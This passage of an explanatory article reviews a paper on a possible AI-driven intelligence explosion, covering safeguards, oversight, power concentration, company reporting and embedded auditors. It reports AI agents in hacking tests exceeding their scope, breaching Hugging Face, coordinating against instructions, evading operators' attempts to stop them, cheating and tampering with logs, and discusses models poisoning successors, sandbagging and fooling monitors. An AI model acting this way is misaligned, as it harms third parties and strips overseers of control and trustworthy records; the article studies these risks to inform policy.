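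The order in which abilities arrive could make this worse. Chan and colleagues give the example of models becoming capable in biology before there are good enough safeguards against misuse. At ten times today's pace of progress, a developer that was six months late with a safeguard would leave people exposed to models five years more advanced by today's standards.

Defenders would also gain less time from restricting a model's release. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If open-model developers sped up as much as the leading companies, a tenfold acceleration would reduce the gap to about 12 days. If they didn't speed up, defenders would have longer to prepare, but a few companies would have abilities nobody else could match.

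### What else would come sooner

Benefits would also arrive early. Besides medical cures, Chan and colleagues mention a possible future technology for building things atom by atom on a large scale.

This means that delay would lead to preventable deaths. If a treatment would save 100,000 people a year, half a million more people would die if it arrived five years later. Anyone who wants to slow AI research has to weigh deaths like these against the risks, and the size of both is unknown.

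However, a cure faces most of the same delays as a vaccine. Doctors have to test it on patients and wait for the results, and a manufacturer has to learn to make it. New forms of cyberattack might therefore appear in the early months of an explosion, well before new medicines, because attacks can be developed and used entirely on computers.

Some benefits might never come without public money. Companies have little reason to develop treatments for diseases that mainly affect poor people, and cheaper research only partly changes that. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could offer tax incentives, computing time, prizes or advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product before it exists.

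The paper also lists the slowness of the physical world among the reasons the effects could be milder. This argument is good for new drugs, materials and machines, but much weaker for software, where an attacker doesn't have to wait for experiments, specialised materials or regulators.

Chan and colleagues also say that AI might surpass people in a few fields first, which would give society more time to prepare for the rest. Their examples are mathematics and cybersecurity, so society would have the least extra time in cybersecurity, where Mythos Preview had already caused alarm.

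Their third reason is that AI could help society respond. They cite a 2024 *Science* paper by Tessler and colleagues, which reported an experiment on using AI to help people find common ground in democratic discussions. More speculatively, they suggest that AI could hasten brain-computer interfaces that let people think and coordinate much faster, though neither would help a government much if it still took a year to pass a law.

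If AI systems become that capable, governments might reasonably leave some problems for them to solve. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider when this would be possible. They picture a century of progress in a decade, also a tenfold acceleration, but of technology in general. They point to challenges that arise early and opportunities that close early. The opportunities are easy to overlook. For example, countries might find it easier to agree on limits while none of them is far ahead, and even a brilliant AI adviser can't restore that situation after one country has taken the lead.

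### What governments could prepare

Chan and colleagues want preparations to start now because legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to build. They propose emergency plans, more use of AI in government, protection against its abuse, and better defences against attacks. Parts of this already exist, mostly because governments or companies needed them for other reasons.

The emergency plans would cover severe disruption of the labour market, geopolitical instability and loss of control over AI systems. GovAI's summary also lists major AI-driven cyber and biological incidents. To be useful, a plan would have to settle in advance who can declare an emergency, what evidence they need and what they may then order. Otherwise officials would spend the first weeks arguing about their powers, and at ten times today's pace, AI would advance about as much in five weeks as it now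 does in a year.

Many countries have plans for pandemics and large cyberattacks, which would cover some of this, but plans for an emergency caused by AI progress itself seem much less advanced. RAND, an American research organisation, recently published a strategy that says the United States should build "break-glass plans" for responding to crises, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*. Clark is also an author of the September warning. In March 2026, RAND published lessons from an exercise about a surprise in cyberspace, which Chan and colleagues cite as a model for war games about an intelligence explosion.

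They also want governments to use AI in policymaking so that institutions can respond faster. Officials in many countries already use language models for tasks such as drafting and summarising. That saves time, but a lot of the delay in government comes from consultation periods, court challenges and votes. An AI system could read a set of safety tests in minutes, but a 30-day review would still last 30 days unless the government changed the rule. It might not want to change it, since some of those delays exist to give people a chance to object.

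A government that relied on AI would need safeguards against errors and abuse. Chan and colleagues propose that its AI systems should have to follow the law, and that it should publish key information about them, such as their model specs, which set out how a model should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish such documents for their own models, so governments have examples to follow. Chan and colleagues also want citizens and civil society to get timely access to AI systems that can help them detect, document and contest unlawful uses of AI. Commercial chatbots already give many people some of this help. Making access timely is harder, because companies use their best systems internally first, and a government might get access to them long before its critics did.

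The most familiar proposal is to fund better medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and tests) against biological threats that AI makes possible. Such countermeasures already exist on a large scale. The United States, for example, keeps a national stockpile of medical supplies for emergencies. But a stockpiled vaccine works against a disease that somebody expected, and AI could help an attacker design an unexpected one. Spending might therefore do more good if it went to defenses that would help against almost any outbreak, such as protective masks, early detection and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Governments can order these today, without knowing which virus they will face, though most take years to build.

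## How humans could lose oversight, and how power could concentrate

The other two dangers in the September warning are that people could lose control of the AI systems that do the research, or that a small group could keep control of those systems and use them to escape everyone else's control. Some evidence for the first danger comes from tests in 2026, in which AI agents repeatedly went beyond their instructions. The case for the second rests mostly on an argument about how states and companies would behave.

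### From less research to less oversight

Chan and colleagues expect oversight to weaken as people do less of the research themselves. That shift has already begun at Anthropic, where AI systems completed 26% of the R&D work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. An engineer who only approves a finished training program has fewer chances than one who writes it to notice anything odd, such as a test score that improves too quickly.

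People might also lose the skill to recognise faults. This is plausible, because most of today's reviewers learned by writing and debugging code, but Chan and colleagues cite no evidence for it. The loss may also be too slow to matter much in an intelligence explosion that lasts a year or two. Experienced researchers wouldn't lose their skills in that time, though AI systems might replace the methods they know with ones they have never used.

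Companies would then have to rely on AI to check AI, as they already do to some extent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. AI agents searched for transcripts of what a model did in each test, and Anthropic scanned about 141,000 of them and found three incidents. But the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

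Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. A person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed about 380 years of full-time work, so reviewing them all without AI was unrealistic. Claude's finding all four is reassuring, but staff already knew about those cases, and a model reviewing closely related models may share their blind spots.

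Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem. They also say recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee, but they cite only the system card for one model, GPT-6 Astra.

The last step is the most speculative. A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could "poison" the development of its successor if it helped to build it, so that the successor shared its aims or escaped scrutiny. The opportunity exists, since Anthropic's researchers use an unreleased model called Model 2 to write software and generate training data for AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Chan and colleagues cite no case of a system using such an opportunity to shape its successor.

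Slanted training data could be hard to catch. Suppose a system writes ten million training examples for its successor and slants one in every thousand. A reviewer who reads 500 of them at random has about a 60% chance of seeing no slanted examples, and might not recognise one anyway. No one knows whether so few examples would change the successor's aims. The system would also need a stable aim of its own and would have to know how to pass it on.

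### The Hugging Face incident

Chan and colleagues' main example of a failure of control is from July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents acted outside their assigned scope and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had switched off some safeguards for the test. The agents coordinated despite instructions to work in isolation from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company used only internally.

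The dates show how poor the oversight was. The agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach a week later and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were behind it. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had entered another company's systems until Hugging Face disclosed the breach. OpenAI had noticed unauthorised activity on its own systems in early July and tried to stop it, but the agents found a way to continue.

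So OpenAI had a warning, acted on it and still missed the most serious part. It later paused some of its training for two weeks, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that companies could analyse their agents' logs and that he was not sure why frontier labs didn't. If he is right, OpenAI might have caught this case by making better use of its existing records.

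The July incident is weaker evidence of how agents behave in ordinary research, where they have more safeguards and nobody is asking them to hack anything. People also regained control, and Hugging Face had contained the intrusion by the time it disclosed it. Chan and colleagues worry that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' infrastructure, in networks that are hard to shut down. In their most extreme scenario, this loss of control leads to human extinction. The incident is evidence that agents can escape, but much weaker evidence that they could avoid being contained afterwards.

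It is also weak evidence of intent. In its technical report, OpenAI called the actions unintended and a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests. An outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, drew on six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt was on contract to it from Redwood Research. Summarising their findings, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents were trying to cheat on the test and also tried to tamper with logs so that their cheating would count.

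The pursuit of a high score is enough to explain the tampering with logs, which might otherwise suggest that a system was hiding a larger plan. These accounts don't show that the agents aimed to harm Hugging Face or gain power, but they don't rule out such aims in other systems. Delangue said he saw "no malicious intent", but he was talking about OpenAI as a company, not its models.

Oversight can fail without any malice from the AI system. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames its own cases on weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations,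 according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

These were all hacking tests with safeguards removed, so the one-in-five figure doesn't measure how often models misbehave in normal use. But an agent that treats a restriction as an obstacle to its task can be dangerous without having any ambition, particularly if it is doing AI research that nobody is watching closely.

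### METR's reasons for calling the risk low

Anthropic regularly assesses the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe. This includes the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems will tamper with them or with the organisation's decisions. In February 2026 Anthropic rated this risk "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low" because of the recent security incidents, SiliconANGLE reported.

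In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supports the rating with a chain of claims, starting with the claim that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. It then argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Finally, it argues that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. These include automated reviews of what the models have done and controls that block some actions beforehand. The report also includes Claude's review of this risk assessment.

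Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's outside assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, as the company had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public report also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

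This is more worrying than the word "low" implies, because an intelligence explosion would remove the limits on capability first. A company could then have the same safeguards and the same uncertainty about its models' aims, but could no longer count on the models being too weak to do serious damage.

The models' exact limits were also unknown. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. By August, Anthropic's staff were heavily using Model 2, which the company considered noticeably better than Mythos 5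 for many internal tasks.

Rapid progress would weaken other parts of the argument too. Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models as evidence that newer ones are not severely misaligned. This is reasonable when each model is a modest improvement on the last. However, Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test.

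The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. They worked under an older arrangement than the one that put METR staff inside Anthropic. METR had also reviewed the automated-R&D section of Anthropic's February report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion of very low risk.

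### When a small lead becomes a large one

Even perfectly obedient AI systems could be dangerous if the wrong people controlled them. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can think and act far more effectively than everyone else. This applies to rival states, companies and the branches of a single government.

Their growth calculation can show how a modest lead might become decisive, for example if one developer reaches full automation six months before its rival, both follow the same path, and neither learns from the other.

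| Months since the leader reached full automation | Leader's software quality, compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 times |
| 6 | 2.6 times |
| 12 | 5 times |
| 17.2 | About 50 times |

The rival stays six months behind throughout. The capability gap barely changes for the first half-year but is far larger by the end.

Better AI software doesn't automatically make a state more powerful. A state with AI software 50 times better would have no more ships or missiles than before, and it would need time to build any new weapons its AI systems designed. Chan and colleagues use cyberspace as their example of a domain where a modest military lead could become decisive, and the argument is most convincing there because software can be used immediately.

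A rival that expects to fall behind like this might strike first, or threaten to. Chan and colleagues take this point from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They also cite it when they suggest that countries make clear whether and how they would deter others from rapidly expanding automated AI research.

The timing makes deterrence difficult. A rival has the best chance of catching up or interfering successfully in the first few months, when there is least evidence that an intelligence explosion has begun. If it waits for clear evidence, it may be too late, so it might act on a suspicion that could be wrong. Even a small chance of permanent defeat may seem to justify a dangerous attack, by the same reasoning that supports preparing for an unlikely catastrophe. Governments could reduce this risk by stating clearly what would provoke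 a response, but only if both sides can tell when it has happened.

### Fewer people who can refuse

Power could also become concentrated within a country. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with privileged or secret access to a frontier system could use it to persuade key decision-makers. Privileged access is already normal inside AI companies, but it is conjecture that anyone could reliably use a frontier model to persuade a minister or a general.

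In the longer run, they argue, automating key state functions would let someone seize or consolidate power with fewer people's cooperation. A ruler who wants to jail opponents or ignore an election result needs officials, police and soldiers to cooperate, and some may refuse. Their sources include *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, on how a small group could use AI to seize power.

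Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 comply is about 12%. If AI systems that obey every order replace 18 of them, the chance that the remaining two comply is 81%. Real refusals are not independent, because both courage and fear can spread among officials, but replacing people with obedient machines still removes chances to refuse.

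This danger depends less on the speed of AI research than the other dangers do. A government could automate its offices gradually with ordinary progress, and a very fast explosion would not by itself put AI systems in charge of police forces or courts. But an explosion might make the systems good enough for the job before legislators had decided what limits to set.

### What could keep the balance

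Chan and colleagues mention several developments that could lessen these dangers. For example, AI could speed up safety research as well as capabilities research. The Claude agents that outperformed two human researchers on a safety problem are an early sign of this.

AI may speed up safety research less if people still have to check the results. Suppose a safety study takes ten weeks, including one week of human checking. If AI does the other nine weeks' work ten times faster, the study takes 1.9 weeks, so safety research speeds up only about fivefold. Capabilities research that needs no such check could go ten times as fast. Skipping the check would close the gap, but researchers would then have to trust the systems whose alignment they are studying. In its risk report, Anthropic considers the possibility that a model might deliberately underperform across many tasks, and concludes that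 safeguards would probably prevent this from leading to catastrophe.

Rivals can also limit a leader's advantage by hiring people who know its methods, reading published research, or training on a leading model's outputs. In the growth calculation, a rival that stayed four months behind would face a 24-fold gap in software quality after 17 months, while a rival one month behind would face a gap of about 3.5-fold. Fast imitation could therefore preserve much of the balance of power. But open models may lag by more than the estimated four months, because outsiders can't compare them with a company's secret internal models.

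Spreading powerful systems quickly prevents any single group from dominating, but it increases the danger of losing control because more organisations have to keep their systems under control. It also lets more people misuse them. Restricting the systems to a few carefully guarded companies reduces these risks but makes it easier for one group to dominate. Chan and colleagues list both loss of control and concentration of power as dangers, but they don't say how governments should choose when protecting against one increases the other, which may be the hardest question their argument raises.

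Technologies that favour defence avoid some of this conflict, and Chan and colleagues note that advances in them could even make the world more stable. A country that is confident its communications and weapons would survive a cyberattack has less to fear from a rival's lead and less reason to strike first. It is hard to know in advance which technologies will favour defence, and the answer can differ between a well-run army network and a small hospital.

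### Safeguards on government use

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require their AI systems to follow the law, to replace the check provided by officials who can refuse unlawful orders. They cite *Law-following AI*, a 2025 law review article by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, including Christoph Winter, the warning's second author. In the example above, automation could make abuse harder if the 18 AI systems refused clearly unlawful orders as reliably as a good official would.

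This safeguard could fail in several ways. The law is often unclear, so a system would have to send doubtful cases to a person or a court. A government could also change the law first, or declare an emergency that makes its orders lawful. It might quietly replace the system with one that obeys every order, unless someone independent could check which system was running. The safeguard also requires developers to make AI systems reliably respect limits. They failed to do this in the tests of 2026, when systems ignored the scope of a test, and such systems might ignore a statute too.

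Chan and colleagues also propose buying AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government, rather than relying only on the systems' own restraint. A legislature could use its own AI system to examine thousands of an agency's decisions and find those that seem to exceed the agency's powers. This would work better if the legislature did not depend on the agency or its supplier for the system and the records.

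The same is true of their proposal to give citizens and civil society AI that can detect, document and contest abuses. A group helping people who have lost welfare payments could use it to compare 10,000 decisions, find a pattern of unlawful refusals and draft the appeals. But even very good AI couldn't do this if the agency kept the decisions secret. And if AI let citizens file 100 times as many appeals while the number of judges stayed the same, most people with a good case would be left waiting.

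## What companies would have to report

Governments have a similar problem because AI companies hold most of the evidence about automated research. A company uses its strongest system internally first and may release it months later or never. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why regulators know little about models used only inside a company. Once a model is public, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it, whatever the company discloses. Regulators get none of this information about a model that only staff use. Such a model may also have fewer safeguards than the public version, and permission to change code or start training runs, so regulators can't learn much about it from the public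 version.

Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments require companies to send standardised reports to officials and outside auditors. Some companies already publish figures voluntarily, but each chooses which ones.

### Three groups of indicators

| Purpose | What companies would report | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Judging how likely an explosion is | Spending on research staff, on compute for experiments and on running AI researchers; how much compute, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes hold research back | Whether more AI labour speeds up research when other inputs stay the same |
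| Detecting the onset | AI's share of research contributions; gains in algorithmic efficiency | Whether progress is accelerating, and whether AI is a likely cause |
| Checking oversight | How the company decides to widen internal use; AI's part in high-stakes decisions; how people supervise the systems; incidents | Whether people still make the important decisions and catch mistakes |

The September paper only lists these indicators. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Alan Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) explains how to measure many of them. It proposes 14 metrics and rates how practical and commercially sensitive each one is.

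The easiest spending figure to produce is the capital share:

compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

Companies already record these costs for budgets and taxes. The share should rise if AI takes over work from people, but it also rises when a company starts a larger training run or chips get more expensive. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would also break compute down by use, including training, experiments, internal AI agents and serving customers. If internal and customer use both double, the company has probably just grown, but if internal use grows tenfold while customer use doubles, AI is probably doing much more of the research.

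Algorithmic efficiency is measured by the compute needed to reach a fixed test score, so it can improve even if the best score a model can reach stays the same.

AI's share of the research is harder to measure because research has no natural unit. One proposal is software that classifies what is on researchers' screens, to see whether they are spending less time writing code and more time checking what AI has written. Staff may object to the surveillance, and the software would miss thinking done away from a screen. Counting researchers could also be misleading, because people may become more valuable as long as a few essential tasks still need them, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before full automation.

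A more serious weakness is that the figures may barely change at the most important stage of automation. Going from 95% to 100% automation raises AI's share of the work by only five percentage points, but it removes the 20-fold limit that the last human tasks put on the speed-up. Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge this problem and that many of their metrics record automation only after it has happened.

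For oversight, they suggest a short survey whenever someone approves a major decision, such as starting a large training run. It would record whether AI proposed the options, analysed the data or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant change. Companies would also list what their AI systems may do without human approval. The list would be easy to compile, but it would not show whether people read what they approve.

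Incident reports would cover attempts by AI systems to subvert the research, such as sabotaging an experiment or manipulating test results. A low count could mean the systems behave well or the monitoring is poor. A company can find out which by instructing an AI system to attempt sabotage in an isolated copy of its research environment and recording how often its monitors detect the attempts.

### A made-up quarterly report

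Suppose a company sends a regulator these figures for two successive quarters:

| Indicator | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | $500 million | $500 million |
| Compute for experiments and training | $1,500 million | $1,600 million |
| Compute for running AI researchers | $500 million | $1,400 million |
| Capital share | 80% | 86% |
| Gain in algorithmic efficiency during the quarter | 1.6-fold | 2-fold |
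| Large training runs started on AI's advice, without significant change | 4 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Serious defects found later in 1,000 AI-written code changes | 10 | 20 |
| Detected attempts by AI to subvert research | 3 | 3 |
| Planted sabotage attempts that monitors caught | 90% | 60% |

The capital share hardly changed, but the breakdown shows that spending on AI researchers almost tripled while spending on staff stayed the same. Efficiency had been doubling about every four and a half months and now doubles every three, so software is improving about 1.5 times as fast. Spending on experiments and training rose by only 7%, which probably can't explain the faster improvement. The regulator would have some evidence that AI labour can speed up research without many more experiments.

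One such quarter would be weak evidence, because a single lucky discovery could produce the same jump. Several would be much more informative and would help economists estimate the returns to research effort.

The regulator could not conclude that an intelligence explosion had begun, because the company got its speed-up by spending $900 million more on AI researchers. If the pace kept rising over the following quarters while spending stayed flat, that would look much more like self-sustaining progress.

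The oversight figures are more worrying. The number of detected subversion attempts is unchanged, but the monitors now catch a smaller share of planted attempts. If real attempts are as easy to catch as planted ones, the true number rose from about 3.3 to 5. That is fewer attempts per dollar of AI work, so the systems may be behaving better. But the company is following AI's advice on more of its training runs while becoming less able to catch sabotage, and a regulator should ask about that first. The doubling in defects matters less for now because, with samples this small, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

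Quarterly reports might also be too slow. In the September paper's growth calculation, the pace rises from about four times today's to more than 11 times in a little over three months. A regulator could read in a report that everything was under control when the figures were already badly out of date.

### What existing rules require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models come closest to requiring such reports. The code sets out how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act.

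| Subject | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use inside the company | Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk from it | Same | Unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that never leaves the company |
| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Same | Detailed reports on models placed on the market; mainly a high-level framework for others |
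| Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Deadlines depend on severity |
| AI's share of research | No figure required | No figure required | A description of how the model helps develop other models, but no set figure |

The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must review their safety measures before they release a model or "use it extensively internally", but the law doesn't define "extensively". The public report on a new model is due only when outsiders get access to it.

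The confidential summaries do cover internal use. But they summarize the company's own risk assessments without the underlying data, and the company can choose a different reasonable schedule if it tells the state. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then trains further and connects to new tools every day in February. By March its abilities could be very different. If each change counts as minor under the company's own criteria, the company does not have to disclose the changes before the next summary.

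The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. If nobody dies or gets hurt and no catastrophe occurs, an AI system's misbehaviour is reportable mainly when the system deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must also have materially increased catastrophic risk, and must not have occurred in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face incident was reportable, in which the agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts but injured nobody.

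New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amendments added the summaries of internal risk. In New York a company needs the regulator's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule. Large developers must also register with the state, so officials will know which companies to ask, though not what systems they have. But the act lacks California's protection for whistleblowers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out. This gap is significant because staff may be the only people who know that a summary is wrong.

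The EU code comes closest to requiring companies to report on automated research. It lists the ability to automate AI R&D as a source of systemic risk. Companies must describe how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and whether they plan to use AI to develop that model further over the next six months. But these descriptions go in the detailed reports, which are due when a company places a model on the market.

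The law is unclear on whether a model used only internally counts as being on the market. Pistillo finds a plausible argument that it does. The AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use" in the EU, and its preamble treats a model built into such a system as placed on the market. But the act excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think speeding up commercial AI development should not qualify as scientific research. I find their reading more convincing, but a company could argue otherwise until a court or the European Commission settles the question.

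Companies that signed the code have had to follow it since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office was due to begin enforcement in August 2026, according to METR (2026). Illinois has since gone further than the other two states by requiring annual independent audits of frontier models, which ML Strategies calls the first such state requirement. President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary federal framework that concerns models before their release. None of these changes creates the standard set of research figures that Chan and colleagues want.

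### Objections to reporting

A company that feared regulation could manipulate its figures by having people click "approve" on work that AI had done and then calling it human research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that independent organisations could help check the results. They also recommend using several metrics together, since each can make up for weaknesses in the others. A regulator could also compare the metrics to look for false figures. If the company in the example claimed that AI did only 10% of its research, it would have to explain why it spent $1.4 billion in three months on running AI researchers.

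Cross-checking works only if the spending figures are accurate, and Kwon and Casper find that neither state law provides an independent way to verify the summaries. California can fine a large developer at most $1 million per violation for a materially false statement. The example company spends that much on R&D about every 37 minutes. A regulator would need stronger penalties or people on site who could check the records.

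Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, because a competitor could learn a lot from how a company divides its compute and even more from how it makes major decisions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect the companies, but they could hide an intelligence explosion. If one company in five were improving its software five times as fast as before and the others had not changed, the average rate would be only 1.8 times what it was before. Officials therefore need each company's figures, even if they publish only the totals.

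There are precedents for this. Drug companies give regulators detailed trial plans and results before their products go on sale, and American inspectors work inside nuclear plants. California already exempts its summaries from public-records requests and limits which officials can see them. A government office holding every frontier company's figures would still be an attractive target for spies, and confidentiality rules alone wouldn't stop them.

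Cost seems a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies, which already track spending, staff and compute. Checking for defects takes more work, but two full-time reviewers could check a sample of about 1,000 code changes each quarter if each took an hour. Systems that detect subversion cost much more, though a company that lets AI run its experiments needs them anyway.

Deciding which companies to cover is harder. A compute threshold is easy to check but goes out of date. If training efficiency doubles every four and a half months, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^25 in about 15 months, and California's law will no longer cover its developer. The state will review its definitions every year from 2027, which might be often enough at today's pace but not at ten times that. Chan and colleagues would instead focus on companies whose systems are at the frontier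 of AI R&D ability or above a set level of it. That is closer to the risk, but someone has to test the systems, and the companies could influence the results.

Regulators would also have to decide which reported figures would justify action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that neither the proposed metrics nor the ones Anthropic publishes come with a level that would trigger limits. This is a fair criticism, since without such a level a regulator could collect alarming figures for years and never act on them.

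Company policies offer a starting point. Anthropic's, for example, sets a threshold at making two years of AI progress in one, based on the average rate from 2018 to 2024. A regulator could require monthly instead of quarterly reports when the pace doubles in a similar way. A false alarm would mean some unnecessary paperwork for the company. Stopping its research by mistake would do far more harm, so an order to stop should require stronger evidence.

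## Auditors and supervisors placed inside the companies

Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider going beyond reports, because a regulator that doubts a company's figures has to send someone to look at the records behind them. They write that governments "could require" independent third parties to evaluate AI systems before a company uses them internally, or to work inside certain companies and audit or supervise their R&D.

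These third parties could be accredited private auditors or government bodies. Some headlines described this as a call for government auditors only, which is narrower than the paper's wording. The paper is tentative about the idea. Chan and colleagues are firmer in GovAI's summary, where "supervising frontier AI companies through embedded auditors" is the first example under their first priority.

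The paper distinguishes auditors from supervisors. An auditor checks a company's claims and practices against a standard and reports the result. A supervisor monitors the company continuously and can press it to change what it does. For auditing, Chan and colleagues cite *Frontier AI auditing* (2026) by Miles Brundage and colleagues, which proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. For supervision, they cite Peter Wills's *Regulatory supervision of frontier AI developers* (2025).

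### Why test from the inside

Outside testers used to get a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which came out the day after the warning, gives three reasons why that is too late. A model can do serious damage while only the company's staff are using it, for example by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, was hoping to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the paper's main example is a good one, because testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development.

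Evaluating a model before internal use would catch some problems sooner, but a company can change the model a great deal after the test. An examiner who stays inside the company can follow the changes as they happen.

### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

Chan and colleagues name two American agencies as models. One, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, normally stations at least two federal employees at each nuclear power plant as resident inspectors. The plant must give them office space and the same access as its regular staff, subject to the usual security and radiation rules. The agency limits how long they can stay at one plant. Inspectors report faults to the plant's managers and to the agency. They can't shut down a reactor themselves, but the agency can fine the operator or order a shutdown.

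The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, part of the US Treasury, supervises national banks and bases teams of its own examiners at the largest ones. By law they can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They settle many problems by privately telling managers what to fix. If that fails, the agency can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. Examination reports are confidential, whereas the nuclear agency publishes most of its inspection reports.

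Both agencies get most of their money from fees on the industries they oversee. A plant or bank still has little influence over its inspectors, because it can't choose them, send them away or stop paying the fees.

The banking model probably suits AI research better than the nuclear one. Nuclear inspectors check a plant against a detailed licence and decades of engineering rules, but nobody has written comparable rules for automated AI research. Bank examiners also apply rules, but much of their work is judging whether a bank manages its risks sensibly. An examiner at an AI company would have to make similar judgements, such as whether staff really understand the training runs they approve.

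### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also used the banking comparison when he proposed in September that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the proposal, under which evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and examine how each company trains its models. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for the others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Both pledges came before the 28 September warning, so the schemes the companies announced afterwards were not simply a response to it.

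On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reported that their access to internal tools and systems is almost the same as that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

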